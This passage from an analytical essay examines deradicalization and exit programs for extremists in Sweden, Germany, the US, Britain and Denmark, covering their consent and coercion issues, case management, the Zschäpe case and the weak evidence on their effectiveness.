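# Deradicalization programs, online redirection and the case for changing people's values

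## What deradicalization programs are and why their acceptance needs explaining

Deradicalization programs try to get people to give up ideas that support extremist violence. Some help members who want to leave a movement, some assign mentors to people who seem to be drifting toward one, and some show adverts to people who search online for extremist material. Exit Sweden, which helps people leave neo-Nazi groups, is among the oldest. One of its clients, whom Positive News' *Life after white supremacy* calls Stefan, was active in the Swedish far right from 2006 to 2015 and took part in about 25 violent confrontations within two years. Around 2013 his convictions began to shift. At university he got to know two elderly men, one from Uruguay and one from Somalia, who saw much the same problems in society as he did, and his racial explanation of those problems stopped making sense to him. He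 had already left the movement when he contacted Exit Sweden because he wanted to reflect on what he had done and been part of. He recalled that the staff made no demands and let him go at his own pace.

### Belief and conduct

Stefan changed both his mind and his behavior, and researchers distinguish between the two. Deradicalization means giving up ideas that support extremist violence, while disengagement means leaving an extremist group or no longer using violence, whatever the person still believes. Griffith University's *When does someone radicalise and deradicalise?* (2020) describes these as cognitive and behavioral change, and adds that criminologists usually call the behavioral kind desistance. But Muibu, Vasaturo and colleagues (2025), in *The use of psychological interventions in tertiary prevention programs*, complain that the literature often treats "deradicalization", "disengagement"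 and "reintegration" as interchangeable. The label "extremism" is also contested. Some organizations apply it only to people who support violence, and others apply it more widely.

People can disengage without deradicalizing. Kimmie Ahlen joined a skinhead gang in central Sweden as a boy and later drifted away, but he kept his National Socialist convictions, according to an interview in Shine's *Swede changes from neo-Nazi past to teaching tolerance value*. Those convictions weakened only after his boxing trainer made him spar with an Iranian-born partner and a teacher he met in jail got him talking. Conversely, Bjørgo and Carlsson (2005), in *Early Intervention with Violent and Racist Youth Groups*, describe members who have completely lost faith in a racist group's politics but stay because their friends are in it.

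The psychologist John Horgan interviewed former members of more than a dozen radical movements between 2006 and 2008. In *Deradicalization or Disengagement?*, Horgan (2008) reported that almost all of them had disengaged but none was deradicalized. Some had left only for a time and then gone back. They had all agreed to talk to a researcher, so the proportion may not hold for everyone who leaves, but the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that people must change their minds before they stop. Bjørgo and Carlsson think that beliefs more often change after people leave, as a result of leaving. Exit Sweden's model of the process follows that order, with motivation, disengagement and establishment in a new life coming before a phase of reflection, in which clients face what they took part in and many ask where the hatred came from.

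The gap between belief and conduct also exists at recruitment. According to Bjørgo and Carlsson, most young people in racist groups join for friendship, protection, status or excitement and adopt racist views afterwards. Some shout the slogans mainly to impress the others. A youth like that may stop attacking people once his ties to the group break, even if no one argues with him about race. Plenty of other people hold radical views and never hurt anyone. Researchers often cite the chapter *Disengagement, De-radicalization and the Arc of Terrorism* for this point, and for the point that some terrorists do not hold radical views.

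In *Deradicalizing Islamist Extremists*, Boucek, Rabasa and colleagues (2011) give two reasons for trying to change militants' beliefs. A militant who quits for practical reasons may take up arms again when circumstances change, and a change of belief makes a return to violence harder. They also expect an ideology to lose its appeal once enough former militants have renounced it. Their definition of deradicalization includes embracing mainstream values, so a person could reject violence entirely and still not count as deradicalized.

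Experts disagree about which goal should come first. *A Guide to Deradicalisation & Disengagement Programming*, from CREST, a British research centre on security threats, ranks disengagement first and treats changed attitudes as one route to it, alongside better social ties, a different sense of identity, nonviolent ways of meeting needs and improved mental health. It still recommends that every program include some work on beliefs. Yet it finds only limited evidence that programs for people already involved in violence achieve their aims, so the claim that changed beliefs make an exit last is reasonable but still unproven. Some organizations make changing beliefs a goal in itself. Life After Hate, an American nonprofit that former white supremacists help to run, wants its clients to leave far-right networks and change their beliefs and identities.

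### Three levels of prevention

Practitioners classify programs by how close the people they address are to violence, using a scheme familiar from public health. Primary prevention addresses everyone, for instance a whole school. *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence*, the protocol for a systematic review, defines secondary interventions as work with people at risk of engaging in violent extremism and tertiary interventions as work with people already involved. Exit programs mostly belong to the tertiary level, as does much of the work in prisons.

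The boundaries between the levels are unclear. A thirteen-year-old who has bought a bomber jacket and started spending weekends with skinheads could count as at risk or as involved. Bjørgo and Carlsson observe that general prevention spends much of its money on young people who would never have got into trouble. Work with those who have begun to associate with a racist scene is better targeted, but often they do not want to quit, and it succeeds less often than work with people who ask for help. A program for committed members can wait for them to make contact, while prevention at the earlier levels usually starts because someone else is worried about the young person.

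### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Persuasion offers people reasons, evidence or testimony that they can examine and reject. Before he founded Exit Sweden, the former neo-Nazi Kent Lindahl spoke at Swedish schools with a Jewish Holocaust survivor and warned pupils against the movement. The pupils could see who was speaking and why, and could disagree.

Manipulation gets around a person's judgment by deceiving them or by exploiting a weakness or a dependence. For example, Bjørgo and Carlsson found that veterans in the Scandinavian neo-Nazi scene protected and helped newcomers to make them dependent, then drew them into illegal activities and tried to close off their ways out.

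Coercion uses force or threats so that a person can't refuse or would suffer for refusing. Some of the programs that Horgan surveys release radicals from prison only after their attitudes and behavior appear to have changed. Prisoners therefore have a strong reason to say they have changed, which makes their statements weak evidence of what they believe.

Real programs mix these. In Yemen's Committee for Dialogue, one of the earliest schemes, Islamic clerics debated jihadists in prison about the basis of their ideology. Mentoring raises a less obvious difficulty. CREST explains in an article that, to build trust, mentors may spend months doing sports with a person who is leaving an extremist group, because trust makes the person more open to their advice. This partly resembles what the neo-Nazi veterans did, but the mentee normally knows why the mentor is there, and the mentor encourages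 him to make friends elsewhere.

### How exit work began

In 1995 and 1996 Norwegian police made mass arrests in the racist youth scenes of Oslo and Kristiansand and found that some participants were 13 or younger. Alarmed parents in one part of Oslo formed groups, with help from local police, to share information and get their children out. The researcher Tore Bjørgo and two of the officers built these efforts into Project Exit, which formally began in 1997 and which Bjørgo, in *Working with Former Extremists*, calls the first of its kind. By mid-2000 the parents of about 100 young people had joined such groups, and only about 10 of those young people were still in the racist scene. Bjørgo and Carlsson do not credit the groups with all 90 departures, and note that most members of racist groups eventually leave anyway. Lindahl started Exit Sweden in 1998. EXIT-Deutschland, which waits for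 extremists to make contact first, followed in August 2000, and within a year 11 of the 16 German states had programs of their own.

### The puzzle

Much of this work aims to change convictions around which people have built their lives. Other practices with a similar aim have a bad reputation. Conversion therapy, which tries to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity, is illegal in a number of countries. From the 1970s, some American families paid "deprogrammers" to seize relatives who had joined new religious movements and hold them, sometimes for days, until they renounced the group. Exit programs, by contrast, receive government money, and even their critics tend not to object to outsiders trying to change a neo-Nazi's mind. Robert Örell, who directed Exit Sweden, told Positive News that it was relevant to ask why society should help people in such programs. A Swiss government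 plan against neo-Nazism was somewhat critical of the exit approach for paying too little attention to the victims of racism.

People targeted by deradicalization programs may well object to the term. A radical Sunni preacher in northern Lebanon told Horgan, in effect, that if nothing is wrong with radicalization, then speaking of deradicalization is offensive and misleading.

Deradicalization differs from conversion therapy in that neo-Nazi beliefs are false and dangerous, while being gay is neither. But this is a weak general rule for deciding which programs are acceptable, because anyone confident that a belief is bad could use it to justify a program, and the families who hired deprogrammers were confident. Saying that the programs only touch conduct does not help much, because Life After Hate and others set out to change more than conduct. Consent explains more, although some adults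 have sought out conversion therapy and some people in exit programs never asked to be there.

### Six questions to ask of any program

The label "deradicalization program" covers very different arrangements, which is part of the difficulty. Bjørgo's *Exit and Rehabilitation of Former Extremists* compares exit interventions by their main goal, organizational form and target groups, among other things. Six questions matter most for whether a program is legitimate, and a program can do well on one and badly on another.

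- Who asked for it? Stefan did. An attempt to change someone's beliefs or values that the person did not ask for is an unrequested program. One agency can work in both ways. In 2001 Germany's domestic intelligence service opened a hotline for right-wing extremists who wanted to leave, and it also approached leading activists who seemed burnt out or discouraged. The hotline drew more serious callers than the service had expected, while the approaches to leaders proved difficult.
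- Who is targeted? It may be a man with convictions for assault, a teenager with new friends or every pupil in a school. Much depends on the definition of extremism in use. If it does not require support for violence, a program can reach people who differ from their neighbors only in their opinions.
- By what method? Often nobody outside can tell. Muibu and colleagues identified 34 programs in 22 countries that used some psychological intervention with people already involved in violent extremism. Published accounts named the type of treatment for only 10 of them. For 14, the accounts mentioned a psychological approach and gave no further detail.
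- By whom? Former extremists, social workers, clerics, police officers and intelligence services all do this work. Many people who think of leaving do not want to betray their friends, and some have regarded the police as the enemy for years. Bjørgo and Carlsson therefore see an advantage for independent organizations, though state agencies have steadier funding.
- How openly? CREST advises programs to include work on beliefs even in places, mostly in the Global North, where it may be expedient to avoid describing them as deradicalization. A client could then enter a program without knowing that his beliefs are among its targets.
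- Is refusal free? Stefan could have stopped going at any time. In the Finnish city of Joensuu, an exit project offered racist or skinhead pupils who broke school rules a conversation with one of its workers during detention. A pupil who declined sat in silence for an hour or two, which is a small price. Norwegian police officers invite a worrying child and the parents to a talk that is officially voluntary, and Bjørgo and Carlsson think it probably makes a particularly strong impression when the police do the inviting. In 2025 Life After Hate's *Mandated Cases* program began to take participants on the orders of a court, and for them saying no presumably has legal consequences.

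## Exit programs that extremists join at their own request

Felix Benneckenstein was 13 when he got to know German neo-Nazis. He liked their music, and later he wrote songs for them under the stage name Flex and drew other people in. After he had spent almost a decade on the far right, fellow neo-Nazis attacked a friend of his, he went to jail, and doubts he had ignored for years surfaced. According to CBS News' *Ex-neo-Nazis man hotline for those who want out*, he then called EXIT-Deutschland, and he and his girlfriend left the movement.

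### From the first call to the end of a case

Bernd Wagner, a former East German police detective, founded EXIT-Deutschland. In the early 1990s he had known Ingo Hasselbach, a leading neo-Nazi who wanted to leave the movement in 1993, when Germany had no professional service to help him. *Ausstieg aus dem Extremismus* (Krause and Wagner, 2023), an account by insiders, describes how the organization handles a case today.

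Someone who wants to leave contacts the program by telephone, email or letter. Staff check the person's identity and whether their reasons for leaving are plausible. From then on, staff act only on the client's instructions, unless they learn of a crime they are legally required to report. They also explain early on what they cannot do.

Safety comes first, because neo-Nazi groups treat people who leave as traitors. Former comrades organize searches for them, threaten their relatives and try to stop them from talking to the police. The danger depends on the group and on how important the person was in it. According to its *Aims*, EXIT-Germany tries to protect its clients, for example by arranging a move within Germany or abroad, a new identity or police protection. Women make up 20 to 30 percent of its clients. Leaving is especially hard for mothers, because the father's custody and access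 rights can tie them to a man who is still in the scene, and some groups regard taking the children away as a crime against the race.

Staff put clients in touch with employers and psychologists and help them deal with public authorities, but they don't provide money or protection from prosecution. In return for this help, clients must cut all ties with their old group and critically examine their past and the ideology behind it.

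EXIT-Deutschland defines an exit as complete only when someone has overcome the ideology as well as left his party and given up violence. Krause and Wagner consider overcoming the ideology necessary for giving up political violence. That is hard to reconcile with Horgan's interviews with former members, most of whom had stopped without changing their beliefs.

Clients can also talk to people who left before them. Benneckenstein now takes calls from neo-Nazis in Bavaria, as part of a network of almost 40 former extremists who work with EXIT-Deutschland. Some callers want to get out immediately, and the network helps them leave quietly. Others want to argue through the whole ideology first, which he counts as progress because they see him as a traitor. Some clients eventually make their exit public. Krause, Wagner and Wichmann write in *Formers in prevention/countering violent extremism (P/CVE)*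 that this can solidify the exit, presumably because it makes going back much harder.

A case usually takes one to three years. Some clients stay in touch for longer, and old cases can become urgent again when circumstances change. A client can quit, and staff end the case if they conclude that he is being dishonest and not seriously trying to leave.

Extremists sometimes ask for help after a program has encouraged their doubts. EXIT-Deutschland runs publicity campaigns meant to strengthen doubts among right-wing extremists, and it hopes that the departure of a leading figure will destabilize the scene he leaves. It also advises worried parents and teachers on how they might draw a young person away from radical ideas. This part of its work is an unrequested program because the young person may not have asked for help, even though the adults contact EXIT-Deutschland voluntarily.

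### A state service and an American one

Germany's domestic intelligence agency, the Bundesamt für Verfassungsschutz (BfV), has run its own exit program since April 2001. BfV's *Exit programme for right-wing extremists* lists a personal exit plan that takes security into account, work on the person's past and ideology, and support with problems such as addiction or debt. The service is free, its hotline is open around the clock, and callers can have a first conversation without committing to anything.

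Since 2015, German federal law has explicitly barred recruiting participants in exit programs as informants, which addresses the worry that an intelligence agency might use them as sources. In a written answer to members of parliament, published as the Bundestag's *Aussteigerprogramm des Bundesamtes für Verfassungsschutz für Rechtsextremisten* (2023), the government added that the agency had not used participants as casual sources either, though callers have to take that on trust. According to the same answer, the agency has been approaching right-wing extremists itself since 2023. Unlike in 2001, it looks for signs that someone wants to leave, whatever their rank in the scene.

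EXIT-Deutschland belongs to a nonprofit company in Berlin, so callers do not have to confide in the state. It is independent of the security services but not of public money. The Bundestag's *Durch Bundesprogramme geförderte Aussteigerprogramme für Rechtsextremisten*, a parliamentary paper on federally funded exit services, mentions EXIT-Deutschland alongside several counseling centers run by charities and associations.

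In the United States, Life After Hate offers a service called ExitUSA to people leaving white supremacist groups. Its government funding has included a grant from the Department of Homeland Security in the 2020 fiscal year. The department then paid RTI International, a research institute, to evaluate the work the grant funded. For *FY2020 Targeted Violence and Terrorism Prevention (TVTP) Grant Evaluation* (DeMichele, Zablocka and colleagues, 2023), the RTI team read program materials, interviewed staff and partners, and sat in on training sessions.

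RTI's evaluation of ExitUSA was a process evaluation, which examines how a service runs. RTI measured outcomes only for a different part of the grant, the training of mental health and law enforcement professionals, who were tested before the training, after it and at a later follow-up. The study can therefore help Life After Hate run ExitUSA better, but it cannot show how many clients would have left extremism without the program. RTI is also not entirely independent, since the department that funded the program paid for the evaluation.

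### How the programs count exits and relapses

Krause and Wagner report that EXIT-Deutschland supported 902 exits in 22 years. The client broke off the process, or staff ended it because he was not serious, in only 17 cases, which is less than 2 percent. They also write that clients who exit successfully do not relapse into politically motivated crime.

The figure of 902 probably covers more than completed exits. It averages 41 a year, slightly more than the 30 to 40 new cases the organization says it takes on each year, so it may include nearly everyone the organization has ever accepted. If all 902 were completed exits, hardly anyone would have dropped out of a process that takes years and can endanger a client's life. That would be extraordinary, and only someone with access to the files could confirm it.

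The relapse claim is even harder to use. It covers only successful exits, and EXIT-Deutschland counts an exit as successful when the client has overcome the ideology. A client's return to racist violence is good evidence that he never overcame it, so his case can drop out of the group whose relapses are counted. Krause and Wagner do not say how long they follow former clients or how they would find out about new offenses. Someone who returns to his old friends but commits no political crime would not count as a relapse.

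The state program's figures are much worse. According to Jungle World, in the program's first year the BfV identified 170 callers who might want to leave and admitted 66 of them, and 27 of those cases, about 41 percent, ended early. The gap between 2 and 41 percent is too large to attribute to better counseling without further evidence, since the two programs may well define a case differently and the state program was new.

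The government gave only rough figures for January 2018 to late September 2023. The hotline received about 230 calls, the program supported a mid-double-digit number of people, and a low-double-digit number left the extremist scene. The government refused to give exact figures, even in the parliament's secure reading room, because with such small groups they might allow someone to identify a participant. At its usual rate, EXIT-Deutschland would have opened roughly 170 to 230 cases over the same period.

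The BfV, Germany's domestic intelligence agency, gave no relapse rate for its exit program. It collects data only until it closes a case and says the law bars it from collecting more afterward. It also declined to count failures, saying that people rarely leave extremism without setbacks and that failure has no clear definition. This makes it hard to judge whether the program works, but it is more candid than reporting a relapse rate of zero without stating the follow-up period.

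### Why few relapses do not prove that a program works

Even if EXIT-Deutschland's figures are right and almost none of its clients return to political crime, the program might have caused few of the exits, because its clients differ from other extremists before anyone helps them.

In an invented example, a scene has 1,000 members, and 100 of them already want to leave and call an exit program. Without help, 90 of the 100 would leave and stay out. With help, 93 do, so the program changes the outcome for three people. Of the 900 who never call, 300 leave over the same period. The program can truthfully report that 93 percent of its clients stayed out, compared with 33 percent of everyone else, but a reader might wrongly conclude that it nearly triples the chance of leaving, because most of its clients would have left without it.

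Nobody knows the real numbers, but EXIT-Deutschland's procedure would produce this sort of distortion. Callers already have doubts, and Krause and Wagner regard the call as normally the first step out. Staff then check the caller's motives and later end cases that they judge insincere. These steps are sensible for an organization with limited time, but each removes people who were likely to go back. Benneckenstein called after the attack on his friend and a spell in jail, when he had more reasons to leave than at any point in the previous decade. Bjørgo and Carlsson note that most members of racist groups eventually leave anyway, and Stefan had left before he contacted Exit Sweden.

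The same procedure could also hide a real benefit, because counting relapses misses most of a program's effect on when people leave and whether anyone hurts them. Krause and Wagner write that callers mostly need help with how to leave and with the consequences. A man may be sure he wants to leave and still stay for years because he fears for his sister. If a program helps him move to another city, he may leave much sooner and be much less likely to be hurt, even if his beliefs hardly change.

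A fair test would compare clients with people who wanted to leave just as much but got no help. Refusing help at random would be hard to defend when callers may be in danger. Researchers could instead follow people who were turned away because a program was full or who had no service in their area. Budget cuts may soon create such a group. According to DW's *Germany* (2026), federal funding for about 200 projects was due to expire at the end of 2026, and the cuts affected 23 of the 40 member organizations of an association that works on religiously motivated extremism.

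### Beate Zschäpe and the problem of sincerity

A program that accepts only people who want to leave extremism must be able to tell who does. This is hardest in prison, where renouncing extremism can shorten a sentence. Conrad Klosinski runs exit counseling at Konex, a police-run center in the state of Baden-Württemberg, and told DW that his staff constantly have to assess whether clients genuinely want to change or are seeking a reduced sentence.

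Beate Zschäpe is the best-known case. She belonged to the National Socialist Underground (NSU), a neo-Nazi cell that murdered ten people, nine of them small businessmen of Turkish or Greek origin. In 2018 a Munich court sentenced her to life in prison and found her guilt particularly severe. German courts can consider releasing life prisoners after 15 years, but after such a finding they must first set a longer minimum term. Zschäpe's 15 years ran out in November 2026.

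According to Particle.news' *Beate Zschäpe Joins Confidential Neonazi Exit Program*, Saxony's exit program turned Zschäpe down in 2023. In August 2025 it emerged that another program, which DW identified as EXIT-Deutschland, had accepted her. A spokesperson for the organization would not comment on individual participants but said applicants must seriously reflect on their crimes and the motives behind them to be admitted.

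Relatives of the victims learned from the media that an exit program had accepted Zschäpe. Michalina Boulgarides, whose father the NSU murdered in 2005, told DW that she believed in exit programs but that Zschäpe was only trying to shorten her sentence. She and other victims' daughters started a petition against any support for Zschäpe, *No more victim-offender reversal* (Şimşek, Boulgarides and colleagues). It had nearly 145,000 signatures by September 2025, according to Daily Sabah (2025). Confidentiality protects clients from revenge, but it makes a dispute like this almost impossible to settle, because outsiders can't see why one program accepted someone whom another had rejected.

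The court ruled on October 27, 2026. It set the minimum term at 24 years, which keeps Zschäpe in prison until at least 2035, according to the Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Gericht* (2026). Her lawyer had asked for no more than 20 years and federal prosecutors for 25. The court gave her credit for admitting that, at least after the first murder, she knew of the later ones in advance. She had denied this at her trial. The court also found that she had distanced herself from Nazi ideas and showed no sign in prison of still holding extremist views. It decided that none of this outweighed what it called her exceptionally high guilt. She did not appeal, and the decision became final (Schebitz, *Zschäpe-Haft*, 2026).

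The Amadeu Antonio Stiftung, a foundation that campaigns against right-wing extremism, thinks the court was right to keep her in prison and doubts her remorse. Its *Neun weitere Jahre Haft* (2026) calls her shame a strategic move and argues that remorse shows in what people do. The foundation says she knows the names and structures of the NSU's support network, which it estimates at 100 to 200 people, and protects its members by keeping quiet.

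Whether she names supporters who are still free is a better test than whether she sounds sorry. Admitting her own part carried little risk for her, since the court had already convicted her of the murders, and it helped her case. Naming supporters would have broken her ties to the scene in a way that is hard to fake. But her silence does not prove that she still holds the ideology. Neo-Nazi groups take revenge on people who testify, and someone could give up the ideology and still be too frightened or ashamed to talk.

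The minimum term depended mainly on her guilt, so the court could set it without being certain that she was sincere. Her sincerity will matter more in 2035. According to MiGAZIN's *NSU* (2026), a court considering release looks at how the prisoner has developed and above all at whether she is still dangerous, normally with an expert's report. Taking part in an exit program could help her then, so she has a reason to continue whether or not she has changed.

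### The suspect in the Berlin Pride attack

On July 25, 2026, an attacker killed at least one person at Berlin's Pride event. Police later shot dead the suspect, a 21-year-old whom German media called Abdul B. The authorities suspected he had Islamist motives. He had attended two intake interviews for a deradicalization program in Berlin in June and July. Thomas Mücke, head of the Violence Prevention Network, a German organization that does exit work, told DW that the man did not seem to want to leave the Islamist scene and that the program would probably not have accepted him.

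Critics took the attack as proof that such programs do not work. It is weak evidence for that, because the suspect had only two interviews and had not become a client. If Mücke is right, the interviewers judged his motivation correctly. But exit programs assess whether someone wants to change, not whether he is about to kill someone, which is what the public wants to know. A man can fail the assessment of his motivation because he is dangerous, and a program that works only with willing clients has little to offer him.

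The case also shows a gap in the statistics, because a program that counts only the people it accepts would record neither a failure nor a relapse here. Counselors at API, a program for people leaving Islamist groups in North Rhine-Westphalia, told DW that they too sometimes conclude that they cannot help someone at that point. A program's success rate would be much easier to judge if the program published how many people it refuses and, where the law allows anyone to find out, what happens to them.

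## Mentoring and case management after a referral

Unlike Felix Benneckenstein, who called an exit program himself, Jama, a 21-year-old student from a Somali family in the Danish city of Aarhus, got a mentor because other people were worried about him. According to Prospect's *How to de-radicalise an extremist* (2018), classmates called Islam barbaric in a religious studies lesson, and he replied that they deserved stoning and that their own country's bombing was barbaric. The classmates told the principal, who called the authorities, and the next day police searched his belongings at home. The police later cleared him, but by then he had missed his exams and could not retake them. A few days later his mother died. He then fell in with a group of young men who watched videos by the jihadist preacher Anwar al-Awlaki and wanted to leave for Pakistan. When the city offered him a mentor, he accepted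 because he feared more trouble if he refused.

A referral from a teacher, relative or police officer starts a program that the person did not request, even if he later agrees to take part. He may have no doubts about his views and no wish to leave any group, and often he has broken no law. The officials who offer help have already collected information about him, so he has reason to wonder whether they are also investigating him. Mistakes do more harm, too, than at an exit hotline, which loses an hour when a caller turns out to be harmless. In Jama's case, the search and the missed exams gave him new grievances shortly before he met the group.

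Most of these programs use case management, in which staff tailor support to one person and work in stages: identification, assessment, planning, delivery, review and closure. Social workers and probation officers do much the same with other clients. Two of the best-known examples are Britain's Channel scheme and the Aarhus model, which the city runs with the East Jutland Police. Channel is part of Prevent, a government program under which schools, hospitals and other public bodies must by law help keep people out of terrorism.

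### From the referral to the panel

A British teacher who worries about a pupil first talks to the colleague in charge of safeguarding. If still worried, the teacher sends the police a referral form, according to the Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026). Specialist officers search police databases and decide whether the pupil may be at risk of radicalization. If they suspect a serious or imminent risk of terrorism, they usually keep the case themselves. England's Children's Commissioner found that 79 percent of child referrals from April 2024 to March 2025 closed without progressing through the program.

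For the remaining cases, a case officer asks schools, health services, housing offices and others what they know about the person. In an example from the government's *Channel duty guidance*, updated in October 2025, an employer refers a worker after Islamist extremist material turns up on the office photocopier. The case officer learns of missed mental health appointments, complaints from neighbors, reports of domestic abuse and an earlier conviction for violent disorder. Some of this information is very important because the worker's spouse and children may be in danger, but officials gather all of it before anyone asks the worker to agree to anything.

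A panel then discusses the case. A senior local official chairs it, the police always attend, and social workers, teachers or health staff join when the case requires them. The panel must decide at its first meeting whether to adopt the case, and it may not monitor someone without adopting the case. The person referred and their family may not attend. The panel can adopt a case before the person consents, so it may start planning support for someone who doesn't yet know about it.

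The Aarhus team that does this work had two social workers and two police officers in 2015, all with other duties as well, according to The Local's *Denmark's 'soft' model for converting jihadists* (2015). Danes call this kind of cooperation between police and social services an "Info-house". Hemmingsen (2015), in *An Introduction to the Danish Approach to Countering and Preventing Extremism*, explains that its staff first ask whether a concern is justified, then whether it is mainly a social problem or a threat to security. They pass threats to the Danish intelligence service, and the city or the local police handle other cases. Danish agencies may share information about someone to prevent crime, but not for a criminal investigation. In Channel, the police have to investigate if shared information suggests a crime. That duty is sensible, but it gives clients a reason to be careful about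 what they tell their mentors.

### Consent and refusal

Channel support requires consent, normally on a signed form. For anyone under 18, a parent or guardian must give it. Under the guidance, consent must be informed and free of coercion. If the panel cannot get consent within three months, it must close the case.

A refusal does not necessarily end official interest. The panel can assess the person again, and the police consider whether to move the case to a police-led partnership, which uses many of the same methods. If parents refuse for a child who may be at risk of significant harm, social services get involved. These steps are understandable, because someone who refuses a mentor may still be dangerous. But a person who knows about them may feel that he is choosing between a mentor and the police. New Humanist (2017) also reported, citing Human Rights Watch, that the British government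 sometimes restricted the travel of people who refused to take part in Channel.

In Aarhus, social workers invite the person to a voluntary interview, according to Apolitical. Danish prisoners cannot shorten their sentences by joining an exit program, which removes one reason to fake a change of heart. Jama was free to refuse but felt that he couldn't. The police had already been in his home, and that could have been enough to make him feel this way without any threat. A signed consent form would not have shown that he was afraid.

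### What mentors do, and where ideology comes in

Channel calls its specialists in ideology and theology "intervention providers", and a minister must approve each one. Ideally, the case officer suggests three, and the panel looks for the best match for the client. Hemmingsen writes that in Denmark, an Info-house tries to use someone the person already knows and trusts, such as a teacher or soccer coach.

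Rashad Ali, a Channel practitioner who had joined Islamist groups as a teenager, told New Humanist that his method is Socratic. He asks clients to explain what they think and why, then gets them to question how they reached those views. One client was a young man who had walked into an English mosque and announced that he wanted to fight in Syria. Mosque staff called an anti-terrorism hotline, and Ali worked with the man for months, until officials no longer thought he posed a risk.

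Jama's mentor, a lawyer named Hussein, started more slowly. At their first meeting Jama searched him for hidden microphones. For three months they mostly ate and talked, and Hussein did not push his own views. Later, when Jama argued that Islam and Danish democracy were incompatible, Hussein agreed that Jama had reason to feel excluded, but suggested that practicing Islam is worth more to God in a country where nobody hears the call to prayer. He also helped Jama study, plan a career and find work. Six months after they met, Jama broke off contact with the group, three of whose members eventually went to Syria.

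Channel gives ideology a larger role than the Danish approach does. A Channel panel must consider sessions with an ideological specialist in every case. Hemmingsen finds that systematic argument about ideology is not an integral part of the Danish approach, which in practice is closer to disengagement than to deradicalization. The difference is smaller in an actual conversation. Hussein tried to change the conclusions Jama drew from his faith without challenging the faith itself.

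*Prospect* contrasts Jama with Adam, a Polish convert to Islam in London who had praised the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. Hanif Qadir, who ran a youth organization, offered to find Adam housing and a job if he deleted his jihadist videos and studied Islam with him. The local Channel panel agreed that Qadir should work on Adam's religious views, but Adam had little interest in theology. The local authority did not provide housing, and Adam slept in a prayer room beside a gym that Qadir's family ran until Qadir threw him out in August 2015. In early 2016, Adam still said he might join a "Muslim army". He seemed calmer a year later, after he had found a home and a job.

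Two cases are too few to show that practical help works and religious argument doesn't. Adam's mentor was also his landlord and for a time gave him paid work, an arrangement that could have ruined any kind of mentoring. Jama had a more patient mentor, but he might never have become violent anyway, since even in the group he preferred emigrating to fighting. Practical help also has a political side. Hemmingsen thinks the Danish approach seems to rest on the assumption that Danish society is so good that anyone who opposes it must have misunderstood something. Hussein spent much of his time teaching Jama to stay calm when people were racist to him, which probably helped Jama but didn't require the people who insulted him to change.

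### Reports, reviews and closure

A Channel intervention provider has five working days after each session to send a written report to the case officer, who is often a police officer. The case officer updates the risk assessment, and the panel reviews open cases every month. Courts can sometimes obtain the records. Clients therefore can't expect the confidentiality they would get from a therapist.

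In one of the guidance's case studies, a 15-year-old planned to travel to continental Europe to join a far-right group. The panel first arranged travel restrictions, then ideological sessions, internet training for the parents, advice on further education and support at school. When an outsider with links to the group got back in touch, the sessions resumed briefly, partly to check whether the pupil had only pretended to change.

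A panel closes a case when it judges that the risk of terrorism has fallen far enough. If the risk rises, the police can take over. The panel must review every adopted case at least twice, 6 and 12 months after closure, using police checks and information from other agencies. Germany's state exit program, by contrast, stops collecting data when a case closes. The panels' follow-up data could be very useful for research.

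### What the reviews found

In 2024 the Campbell Collaboration, which produces systematic reviews of social policy, published the finished version of *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence*, by James Lewis, Sarah Marsden and colleagues. Marsden and Lewis report that the team went through nearly 70,000 papers in seven languages. The review includes 47 studies of how programs carry out their work, but none met its standard for judging whether the programs are effective. That standard required an experiment or a strong comparison between people who got the support and similar people who didn't.

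The 47 studies are still useful to anyone running a program. They suggest that good cooperation between agencies helps, as do skilled mentors who suit their clients and win their trust. In these studies, staff used risk assessment tools inconsistently and disagreed about what counted as a risk. Eleven studies looked at voluntary and mandated work, but the benefits of each remain unclear. Practitioners seem to prefer clients who come voluntarily, and they struggle with those who won't. Comparing the two groups' outcomes directly would be misleading, because volunteers, like callers to an exit hotline, are probably more ready to change.

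A second Campbell review, *Non‐Criminal Justice Interventions for Countering Cognitive and Behavioural Radicalisation* (Lewis, Marsden and colleagues, December 2025), covers work with people up to the age of 19 outside the criminal justice system. Of its 29 studies, only one, Kolbe (2019), qualified as evidence on effectiveness. Kolbe compared two sets of at-risk young people in an East African city. Both attended a group program, and one also got individual support at home. Those with the extra support were less likely to join a violent extremist group (odds ratio 0.181, 95 percent confidence interval 0.037 to 0.896).

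Odds compare how many people do something with how many don't. If 20 of 100 young people join a violent group, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 0.181 means the odds with home support were about 18 percent of the odds without it. In this invented example, the odds would fall from 0.25 to about 0.045, so roughly 4 of 100 would join instead of 20.

That is a large effect, but the estimate is very imprecise. The interval covers results that fit the data reasonably well, from about 1 of 100 joining to about 18, which is hardly better than 20. It allows only for chance, and Lewis and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be serious. If the families who got home support were already more determined to keep their children out of armed groups, for example, their children might have done better even without it. Because everyone attended the group program, the comparison cannot show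 whether that program helped.

Researchers have not tested mentoring well enough to know whether it works. Lewis and colleagues add that the lack of studies gives no reason to think prosecution works better.

### Why so few programs measure their results

For *Evidence or Instinct?*, Maiberg (2025) interviewed 12 practitioners in Europe and North America who help people leave extremism. Nine favored, in principle, using tools to measure progress, but only half used standardized tools or fixed criteria. The others relied on instinct. Some thought they would know when a client had changed, and some who were former extremists themselves went by what had helped them.

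Some of their reasons made sense. One youth worker disliked paperwork and didn't want to resemble the police or a probation office. Two practitioners had training in risk assessment tools but considered them unreliable or had seen people misuse them, and one feared that a mistake could prevent a prisoner's early release. Half knew of no tool that suited their work. Four hesitated to report success because a client might relapse years later and they could lose their funding or their credibility. All 12 had seen clients go back to their movements. Maiberg found this small group partly through personal recommendations, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere, but the fear about funding is easy to believe. Maiberg suggests that programs and funders agree in advance on what happens if a client relapses.

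Even if practitioners agreed to a trial, its effect would be hard to detect because very few people commit terrorist attacks. Suppose that 1 in 100 Channel clients would commit one without mentoring, which is almost certainly too high, and that mentoring halves that rate. A trial would need about 9,400 people, half of them mentored, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. By the Home Office's count, Prevent has supported a little over 6,000 people since 2015.

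Researchers could measure a more common outcome, but they do not agree on which one. People can easily fake their attitudes, and getting a new job may have nothing to do with terrorism. Control groups also raise an ethical objection, because random assignment could deny a mentor to someone who later kills people, and few officials would want to explain that decision.

### A trial that could work

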